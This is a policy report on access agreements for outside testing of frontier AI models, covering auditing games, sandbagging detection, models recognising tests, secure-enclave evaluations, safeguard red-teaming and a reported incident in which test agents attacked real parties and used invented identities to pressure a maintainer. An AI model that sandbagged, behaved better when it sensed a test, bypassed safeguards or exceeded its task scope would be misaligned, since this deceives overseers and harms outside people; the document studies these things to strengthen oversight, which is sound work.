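Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 for very large advances or when the decision to release depends on the results. Choosing a level is difficult because someone, usually the developer, has to judge how large the advance is before the tests begin. A public body could avoid relying on that judgement by agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as the amount of computing power used in training, or by starting at AL2 and asking for more access if the results are worrying.

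A developer also cannot make up for shallow access by providing many documents. Some flaws, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change the model's behaviour), are very hard to find from outside, even with the whole training dataset. A tester with one week will also not have time to read all the documents.

### The RUSI framework

Hurel and colleagues considered access from the developer's perspective, focusing on what could go wrong. Their taskforce at RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025 on the risks of outside evaluation, the kinds of access that create them and ways to reduce them. The workshops and separate consultations involved 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and civil society. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

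The study distinguishes seven security risks. An intruder or a dishonest evaluator could steal the model, learn enough about how it was made to build a similar one, tamper with it, or bypass its safeguards. Someone could also expose secrets by accident, steal an evaluator's login details, or keep using access that should have ended. In a matrix, the study rates how much each kind of access contributes to these risks and to the use of the model as a weapon. A rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly.

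Permission to alter a model's internals is rated the riskiest kind of access, with high risks of tampering, bypassing safeguards, weaponisation and lingering access. Sending questions to the model is among the safest, but the risk of bypassing safeguards is still rated high. Evaluation data and results are rated as having a high risk of accidental exposure. An attacker could use a list of a model's weaknesses, so a public body has to protect its own reports as well as the model.

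The main question the experts left unresolved was what counts as adequate access. Hurel and colleagues don't try to settle it, but they say it could become a point of contention between developers and evaluators. They think a single definition would be "challenging, but not impossible", because different tests need different access. They also acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that the ratings depend on judgement. For example, it is debatable whether training data is more sensitive than evaluation data, because training data would help a rival copy the model, while evaluation data would help a criminal attack it.

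The matrix rates the risks of granting access but not the risk that a tester with too little access will miss something, which the study acknowledges elsewhere. A developer could therefore use the matrix to justify refusing almost any request for access. Hurel and colleagues did not intend this, since they argue against blanket restrictions, but a public body that negotiates from their matrix should bring its own list of what limited access would leave untested.

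### Scope, time and number of runs

A scope clause specifies which models the tester may use and for what. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators ask only for what their test needs, and that developers make it technically difficult to extract anything more. This protects trade secrets and limits the damage if an evaluator's account is compromised. It also makes unexpected findings harder to investigate. For example, a tester with permission to test a model for chemical weapons risks may notice that it is lying about its own work, but have no right to look further. A good clause would let the tester ask for a wider scope and require the developer to answer within a day or two.

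The clause should also name the model version, because a model can change significantly during a 20-day test, as Charnock and colleagues warn. The test settings also matter. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings. If an agreement covers only the bare model, the tester won't learn much about the model with its tools and filters.

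Short deadlines help keep the release on schedule and limit the demands on the developer's staff. But Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed. They instead use public benchmarks and standard techniques, which the developer has probably tried already.

Developers also limit how many times a tester can run the model. This saves computing power and makes it harder to copy the model by collecting its answers in bulk, a technique called distillation. But it also makes testers less likely to see the model's rare behavior.

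### An invented example

Suppose an institute plans 200 tasks, with 10 attempts at each task in each of 3 settings, for a total of 6,000 runs. The developer allows 300 runs a day, so the plan would take 20 days. The agreement gives the institute only 14 days, which is enough for 4,200 runs. To keep all its tasks and settings, the institute has to cut the attempts from 10 to 7.

How much the shortened plan matters depends on how often the behaviour the institute is looking for occurs. If it occurs in a proportion *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the full plan would give a 99.8% chance of seeing it and the shortened plan gives about 98.5%, so the institute has lost very little. A tester with only one day, enough for 300 runs, would have about a 26% chance and would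 most likely report that the model never did it.

The 98.5% figure is optimistic, however. If the behaviour occurs in only one of the three settings, only 1,400 of the runs count, and the probability falls to about 75%. The runs may not be independent either. The seven attempts at each task in each setting start from the same instructions, so they might all go the same way. If they always do, the 4,200 runs give no more information than 600 independent runs, and the probability is about 45%. The institute was therefore right to cut attempts rather than tasks, at least for finding rare behaviour. The extra attempts would matter more if it wanted to know how reliably the model can do each task.

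A deadline also leaves no extra time if something goes wrong. If the developer replaces the checkpoint after a week and the institute has to start again, it has 2,100 runs left, enough for three attempts at each task in each setting.

If none of the 4,200 runs showed the behaviour, the institute could say with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about once in 1,400 runs, assuming the runs were independent. A model that did a million similar tasks a day might still show the behaviour about 700 times a day.

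### Computing costs and conflicts of interest

If the public body pays for the 6,000 runs, its budget limits the test, a serious constraint for a body as poorly funded as CAISI. If the developer pays, it decides how much testing to subsidise. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model. METR could probably manage without this support, as it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but a smaller body might not. An agreement that promises a number of runs would be safer than one that promises a sum of money, because a new model can cost much more to run than its predecessor.

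Free tokens create a mild conflict of interest. Proposals for handling more serious conflicts have come mainly from discussions of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to some of its systems and staff. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or do other significant business with them. It also says evaluators should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. The signatories want each developer to admit several evaluators, who can then tell the public where they disagree.

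These rules protect the findings, but they reduce the already small number of available experts. A consultancy with a large corporate practice might have to choose between evaluating a developer and selling it other services. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as one of the company's evaluators, and under the letter's terms Accenture could not do other significant business with Anthropic.

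The letter's minimum conditions on commercial ties would not rule out donations from a developer's employees. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control. This disclosure lets readers judge whether an evaluator can comfortably criticise a company whose staff supply a third of its income.

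In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions the independence of the Forum itself, a group of twelve organisations, many of which share donors and staff with the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he examines the conflict-of-interest rules in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for outside evaluations. He says the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, so an evaluator could receive a lucrative job offer from a developer while assessing it.

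He also argues that AEF-1 can't address the leverage a developer gets from controlling future access. An evaluator who wants to test the next model has a reason to go easy on this one. The same is true of public bodies such as UK AISI, which doesn't need a developer's money but does need its goodwill to test unreleased models. The developer would have to promise access to its next few models whatever the tester finds, or a law would have to require it. A rule about shareholdings would not help. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports a related concern among experts, that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, though a government at least chooses its own testing institute.

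### Handling of models and data

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access to a model. In 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In August 2026 the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

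The proposed precautions come mostly from ordinary computer security. Hurel and colleagues list security screening for staff, a record of every session, secure enclaves (sealed parts of a computer that protect their contents from the computer's operator) and destruction of the data afterwards. Charnock and colleagues add reading rooms on the developer's premises and accounts that expire automatically. Evaluators also impose rules on themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. The most restrictive covers unreleased models, which only the researchers directly involved may discuss, and only by codename.

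Several of these precautions can undermine a test. If the developer reviews the record of every session, it learns the tester's questions, which may end up in a later model's training data. This would be worse if the questions contained government secrets. Destroying the data prevents anyone from checking the result afterwards. A ban on logging answers in bulk, which Hurel and colleagues suggest as a defence against distillation, could stop testers from keeping the full transcripts that support their findings. If only three people in an institute may know about a model, they may be unable to consult the colleague most likely to spot a mistake.

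In principle, software could hide the tester's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the tester. Charnock and colleagues think these tools still need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large models. Until then, an agreement could forbid the developer to train on the tester's questions and have a third party hold the transcripts instead of destroying them.

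### Liability

The published proposals contain much less about liability. Hurel and colleagues recommend liability waivers or a "safe harbour" for good-faith research, meaning a promise not to take legal action against testers who do what the ordinary terms of service forbid. Without such protection, cautious testers will avoid the harshest attacks, which are often the most informative. The protection depends on how good faith is defined, and a developer that has just received an embarrassing report is a poor judge of whether the tester acted in good faith.

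Researchers and expert groups also propose that a tester who discovers a dangerous ability must tell the developer within a fixed number of hours. This protects the public by letting the developer act before anyone else finds out. However, it also lets the developer quickly fix only the reported example and then describe the report as out of date. The tester should therefore be able to test the fix and publish both the original result and the new one.

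A liability waiver between the developer and the public body does not cover claims by third parties. If a model under test breaks into another company's computers, as several have, that company will want compensation. Hurel and colleagues do not propose how the developer and the public body should divide the cost. A public body that runs the test environment itself would be wise to agree on this with the developer before the test, especially if the developer has supplied a model with its safeguards removed.

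### Publication and redaction

Reuters reports that on 14 October 2026 METR proposed terms for embedded evaluation. Developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and the terms also call for openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews let employees mention problems they would not raise in front of a manager. Timely publication prevents a developer from holding back a report until the model is obsolete. Disclosing the limits on evaluators' access lets readers tell whether the evaluators found no danger or did not look for it.

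Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For instance, details of how a developer trained its model could help a competitor and also explain why the model deceives its users.

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It prefers to show the material to evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can rely much on such conclusions yet. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so evaluators have no agreed standard for certifying a model. Other researchers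 therefore need to see the evidence and debate it.

Cotra's argument is stronger for loss of control than for chemical weapons. Testers have better methods for chemical weapons, and the evidence may be dangerous to publish, so a short verdict from a competent institute could be useful. In both cases, an evaluator should be able to mark each redaction and object to it publicly. Anthropic has agreed to this for METR. Unlike a nonprofit, a public body can give ministers and regulators the full report and the public a redacted one. It may also have to answer freedom-of-information requests, so a developer will want to know which of its secrets the law would protect.

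A report is useless if the developer has too much control over its publication, but a developer with too little control may be more careful about what it shows evaluators. If every internal document could end up in a public report, the developer's lawyers will want to read each one first. The open letter's signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control. Evaluators should have that control over all their conclusions, but giving the developer a narrow and visible power to redact technical details seems fair in exchange for access to them.

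### Ending the agreement

Hurel and colleagues focus on access that lasts too long. They recommend login details that expire automatically, a checklist for closing accounts, and a search for accounts no longer in use. These measures are inexpensive and protect the developer from an intruder who finds an old password, but they also prevent the public body from returning after its access ends. Charnock and colleagues point out that other researchers can repeat a test only if the same version of the model remains available after the developer has replaced it. A developer could keep an archived copy on its own servers and let the public body return to it for a year or so.

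A public body is more likely to worry that its access will end too soon, which a voluntary agreement allows. A contract could let it finish any test already under way and publish whatever results it has, along with the fact that the developer ended the testing. These terms would not restore access to the model, but they would make withdrawing it embarrassing for the developer.

### Untested terms

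All these proposals rest on expert judgement, and most of the experts have something at stake. Evaluators wrote the open letter and METR's terms, and they would benefit from deeper access. Google supported the RUSI study, and staff from leading developers took part in its workshops. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information about what developers grant, so their levels may not match what happens in private, and they accept that others could read the Code differently. The RUSI ratings are only informed opinion because nobody has published a count of how often evaluators leak secrets, data that Hurel and colleagues themselves ask for.

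Developers have tried few of the proposed terms, though Anthropic adopted some of them in October 2026 in its arrangement with METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. All of these evaluators are private. Public institutes have begun to write their own guidance. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU, issued a best-practice document on outside evaluators. The terms on which CAISI and UK AISI use developers' models are unpublished, so they could be better than any of these proposals or much worse.

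## Experiments on whether deeper access changes what evaluators find

Proposals for graded access, such as the three levels from Charnock and colleagues, assume that testers with deeper access to a model will find more problems. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the results show how the system would behave in practice, but leaves open when deeper access is worth the added risk. Researchers have since begun to test the assumption by planting faults in models and counting how often investigators find them.

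### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden fault, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) describes a game in which four teams with unequal access examined a model that secretly aimed to exploit flaws in how its training was scored. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). But with only four teams and one model, the effect of access can't be separated from the teams' skill.

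In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI gave investigators more access partway through a game. One team of three or four people prepared five models, of which three were honest and two sandbagged, or underperformed on purpose. A second team of the same size, the investigators, had to work out which models were sandbagging. In the first phase, they could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal values. They had 160 person-hours, or about a week for four people. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models further.

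The table shows how likely the investigators thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really did | After phase one | After phase two, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

An answer counted as correct if the investigators put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a model that was sandbagging, or at 50% or less for an honest one. By that standard they got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, while calling every model honest would have got three right.

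The investigators relied mainly on black-box methods in the first phase, and these failed badly. When Cedar held back, it made the same sort of mistakes as a smaller model, so its answers looked natural. The investigators wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They were almost certain that Yew was sandbagging, but it was a small public model padded to look larger, and it did poorly because it was weak. The investigators expected more from a model of its apparent size, even though they had an ordinary copy of the same small model for comparison.

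The probes did better, picking up signs of deception in Cedar across many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless quirks, such as Baobab's habit of using double negatives. The investigators couldn't tell how far to trust the probes and made little use of them.

Training made the largest difference. The investigators took one correct worked answer to a task, trained a model on it repeatedly and measured how much its score improved. Cedar's scores jumped, which revealed that it had been underperforming deliberately. The investigators missed Oak because they ran out of time before training any model on the hacking exercises. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak this way after the game, its score on those exercises rose by 35 percentage points. But honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a science exam, so the investigators continued to suspect it.

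These false alarms may not matter much to a public body that wants to know what a model can do rather than whether the model was hiding it. Training on a single demonstration brought both sandbaggers up to at least their full performance. The investigators had the weights, but a developer could in principle offer this kind of training through an API, as Charnock and colleagues propose for AL2. The game therefore supports AL2 more clearly than AL3.

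The investigators had more time as well as more access in the second phase, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from access. The planted sandbagging may also have been unusually easy to remove. Each sandbagger performed fully when a password appeared in its instructions, and Taylor and colleagues warn that training might work less well on a model with its own reasons for sandbagging. The game also didn't involve an agreement between a government and a developer. The models were adapted from openly published ones, so nobody had to negotiate for the weights or for permission to train them, and the results don't show how much of this access a developer would grant.

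Concealment accounts for much of the difficulty. In a practice game with simpler models, the same investigators needed only 40 person-hours to catch one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, and they accused no honest model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing methods on models that sabotaged the company but had no training in hiding it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. These results are reassuring about clumsy saboteurs but give little evidence about the capable, secretive ones that worry safety researchers most.

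### Automated investigators

Games with human investigators are slow, and the investigators can't play again once they know the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead, which let them compare tools on a much larger scale. They prepared 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely admitted to these behaviours when asked. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

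The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which was a black-box tool. This tool gave the model fragments of plain text to continue, without the usual division into user and assistant, and used a second AI model to write many varied fragments. The agent also succeeded in more than 50% of runs with each of two other black-box tools, one that supplied the opening words of the model's answer and one that had the model write the user's next message.

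White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat on the models with the strongest training against confession. One tool, which altered a model's internal numerical values to make it more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3% because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent time investigating them.

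This result may not contradict Casper and colleagues, because the agent often had good evidence and failed to use it. For example, one white-box tool pointed to programming contests when the model's hidden fault was cheating on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Taylor and colleagues' human investigators had a similar problem with probes that were right about Cedar. Both studies suggest that white-box access is of limited use to a public body without specialists who can interpret the results. An expert, or a stronger agent than Haiku, might have got more from the same tools.

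"Black-box" access varies widely. An ordinary chat window doesn't let a user write the beginning of the model's answer or remove the conversation format. A public body has to ask for those permissions to use the most successful tools in this experiment, but it doesn't need the model's weights.

These results may not carry over to natural faults. The narrow training used to plant a behaviour can leave traces that are easy to find, and a fault that emerges gradually over months of ordinary training may leave fewer. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted and protected the behaviour. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

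### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested, and if they then behave better than they would with real users, the results will be too favourable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

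Some of the best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from white-box work by a developer. Anthropic weakened internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with suspicion that a situation was fake. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, though *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this happened only in some cases. An outsider with black-box access could not have run the experiment, because it required changing the model's internals.

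Other studies have found smaller effects. Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed statements such as "this may be a test" in the written reasoning of open-weight models, and the models' answers barely changed. Both results can be true if a model's internal representation of being tested affects its answers more than what it writes about the test. In that case, an evaluator can't rule out the problem by searching the written reasoning for mentions of tests.

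*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that when UK AISI asked Claude Opus 4.6 about an interaction afterwards, the model identified it as a test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The share of interactions in which the model mentioned this unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Asking afterwards isn't conclusive, because the question may suggest the idea to the model. Outsiders also often can't read all of a model's reasoning. The specification-gaming study had only limited access to it for most of its models, a problem that an access agreement could solve without revealing any weights.

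Donnelly and colleagues, funded by UK AISI's Alignment Project, tested whether white-box methods could detect when a model is aware of being evaluated but does not say so. To have a model whose awareness they could check, they trained an open-weight one to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict from the model's internal values whether the symbol would appear.

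They scored each method on how well it separated conversations with the symbol from those without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They tried three families of methods on four sets of prompts:

- The best of ten probes had a median score of 0.661.
- The best of 22 readings from the Jacobian Lens, which translates internal values into likely words, had a median of 0.717.
- The best result from an activation oracle, a second model trained to answer questions about the first one's internal values, had a median of 0.632.

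Even these figures overstate typical performance, since each is the best of many attempts. On one of the four sets, all three did little better than chance. The model was also an easy test case in some respects, because it relied on obvious cues such as multiple-choice questions. The experiment used only one model, but it gives reason not to assume that a public body with white-box access could certify that a model was unaware of a test.

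White-box access may be more useful for changing a model's behaviour than for interpreting its internal states. Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal values so that it acted in a test as it did with real users. On the § model, however, a black-box method worked better. Telling the model in one sentence that it was not in an evaluation cut the rate at which it produced the symbol to below 1% on every set of prompts tested. Adjusting its internal values reduced the rate only from 99.7% to 90.6% on a standard multiple-choice exam. The sentence might not work on a more suspicious model, and the symbol shows what this model recognised rather than whether it would behave differently.

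### Double-blind evaluation

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of outside testing do too little to protect both sides' secrets, particularly the evaluator's. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models.

They propose running the test inside a secure enclave, whose chip encrypts everything in its memory. The procedure works as follows:

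1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code for the test.
2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and checks that it matches the software they agreed on. A key built into the chip produces the signature, so the cloud company can't easily fake it.
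4. If necessary, each side supplies a dummy model or dummy questions, so that the other can write code that fits the real ones.
5. Both sides send their real material to the enclave in encrypted form. They can hide parts of their code from each other, provided that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever is entitled to them and shuts down.

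OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes the software for this procedure, first tried it with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. The trial used public stand-ins for both sides' secrets: GPT-2, an old model, replaced a Claude model, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time drafting and approving the computation. The total presumably excludes any internal approvals each organisation needed beforehand.

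In the 2024 trial, the parties had to trust the chip's maker and the Microsoft and NVIDIA services that checked the fingerprints. The researcher running the test could also see the model's design, which a developer would not normally accept. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not protect anyone's actual secrets.

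In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum announced that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in two trials that year. The evaluators did not see the model's weights or show Google their questions. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, used unpublished questions on weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues give no scores or timings for the trials, but they say that legal agreements and code review now delay the process more than computing does.

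The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. The guarantee normally depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding, but here the cloud company was also the developer. Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint, and outsiders could not rebuild every part of the software to check it. Some of Google's code for running the model also remained closed to inspection because replacing it with open code would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them, but a government with secret questions about weapons might not, at least until someone other than the developer runs the enclave and checks the fingerprint.

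Encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, which partly answers Charnock and colleagues' doubts about efficiency. But the trial ran on a single processor. The largest models need many, and the timing of messages between processors could leak information about the model. An evaluator who can't see the weights also needs some way to confirm that they belong to the model on sale. And hiding the questions from the developer doesn't stop the model from recognising a test.

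CAISI is at an earlier stage. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March to study evaluations in which the model, data or questions stay confidential, including for national-security reasons. It describes planned research and reports no trial. The agreement gives CAISI a partner that has the software, but a developer would still have to agree to put its model in the enclave.

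## Reports from evaluators who worked on developers' systems

In the auditing games, researchers planted the faults and chose how much the investigators could see. In a real evaluation, the developer decides how much the testers can see, nobody knows beforehand what there is to find, and the testers may need permission to describe what they find. Nobody repeats a real evaluation with different access, so the cases in this section can't be used to measure how much access matters, but they show what developers have let evaluators use and what happened afterwards.

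### CAISI and UK AISI at OpenAI and Anthropic

The American and British institutes published their own reports on the first unreleased models they tested together. UK AISI lists joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In 2025 the institutes also attacked the defences around the companies' products, and the developers published the detailed accounts of that work.

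OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects. In the first, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a customer's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped it learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two vulnerabilities that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the customer on websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

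Accounts differ on who first underestimated the flaws. According to OpenAI, CAISI's team initially thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker, and changed its mind after more work. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, attributes that first judgement to OpenAI's engineers. If CyberScoop is right, OpenAI might have left the flaws in place if no outsider had persisted, which would make this a stronger case for public testing. OpenAI was closer to the events but had more reason to prefer its own version. Either way, CAISI seems to have found the flaws after the release, so early access helped it understand the product sooner but did not stop the flaws from reaching customers.

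UK AISI's project at OpenAI began in May 2025 and went deeper. Its red team, whose members attack systems with the owner's permission, tried to get past the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI gave the team:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- reduced-safeguard models
- the company's internal policy guidance on biological misuse
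- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse
- test conditions with particular defences switched off, including the system that bans offending accounts.

UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again, sometimes using a version OpenAI had built for testing. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its rules or to retrain its filters. By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. A general method for getting past all of them now required sophisticated techniques, and developing such a method set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

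None of the published British memoranda promises access like this, and OpenAI provided it two months before signing its own.

UK AISI could read the monitors' reasoning and keep testing after attacks that would have gotten a criminal's account banned. OpenAI acknowledges that this exposed failures an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find. A dozen vulnerabilities found this way may therefore make the product look more exposed than it was. But a safeguard that fails only against a well-informed attacker is still worth repairing, because details of its design can leak.

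The fixes do not seem to carry over fully to new models and new dangers. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that in 2026 the same institute's red team got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips after about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said companies try to fix what the team finds and then report back.

CAISI and UK AISI also worked with Anthropic in 2025. NIST credits the work at the two companies with concrete security improvements, but both NIST and UK AISI directed readers to the companies' blog posts for the details. UK AISI says its red-teaming is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers improve their security. Developers' blog posts are less useful for informing governments than for improving security, because a developer can choose which vulnerabilities to mention and has an incentive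 to choose the ones it has fixed.

### UK AISI's tests of July 2026

UK AISI's most serious known failure happened in its own test environment and involved models lent by Anthropic and OpenAI. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Over the previous three days, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

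According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the test compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a hacking exercise. Seven models made 122 attempts. In ten of these, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions (17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, though in several cases only someone's vigilance had prevented it.

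Mythos 5 made 43 of the attempts and went out of bounds in nine, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 attempts, and the other five models in none of their 44. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort.

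UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download the tools a human attacker would use, so they did not have to break out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it is allowed to do as a trusted tester. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the permitted scope. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because earlier models had not clearly needed that instruction. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it accepts that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as the models improved.

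The institute had worked on related problems that spring. In March it published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer system. In April it reported that an agent in one of its own sandboxes had worked out the institute's name. This research on agents trying to learn about or escape their sandboxes is little help when the testers have left the sandbox unsecured.

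Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told The Indian Express that UK AISI had caught the behaviour and stopped it quickly. The institute ended every run within an hour of the alert, but general security monitoring raised that alert up to three days after the first unsanctioned action.

Most of what is known about the incident comes from UK AISI. When Scientific American covered it in *AI agents went rogue again*, the government made none of the institute's staff available for comment. UK AISI published a technical report and described its own mistakes, which was more than it had to do. It also planned an independent review by METR, and the two were still discussing the review's scope in August. In October, UK AISI published its own investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

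After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations. With support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened the controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments, as it had promised in August. Agents no longer get internet access by default, and the new monitoring is meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

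The pause lasted about two months, but some work on the newest models continued. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Testing in simulation protects the public from such attacks, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently outside it.

The incident was probably not the main reason Anthropic left UK AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

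### Who answers for harm

The July incident is hard to blame on one party, because Anthropic supplied the model that took most of the actions, and UK AISI built the environment, wrote the faulty instructions and ran the test.

The comparison between models counts against the developers, because five of the seven never went out of bounds under the same general conditions, though those five may have been less capable of causing trouble. Mythos 5 went out of bounds even in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended. It also counts against UK AISI that tighter network controls would probably have prevented the actions whichever model was running.

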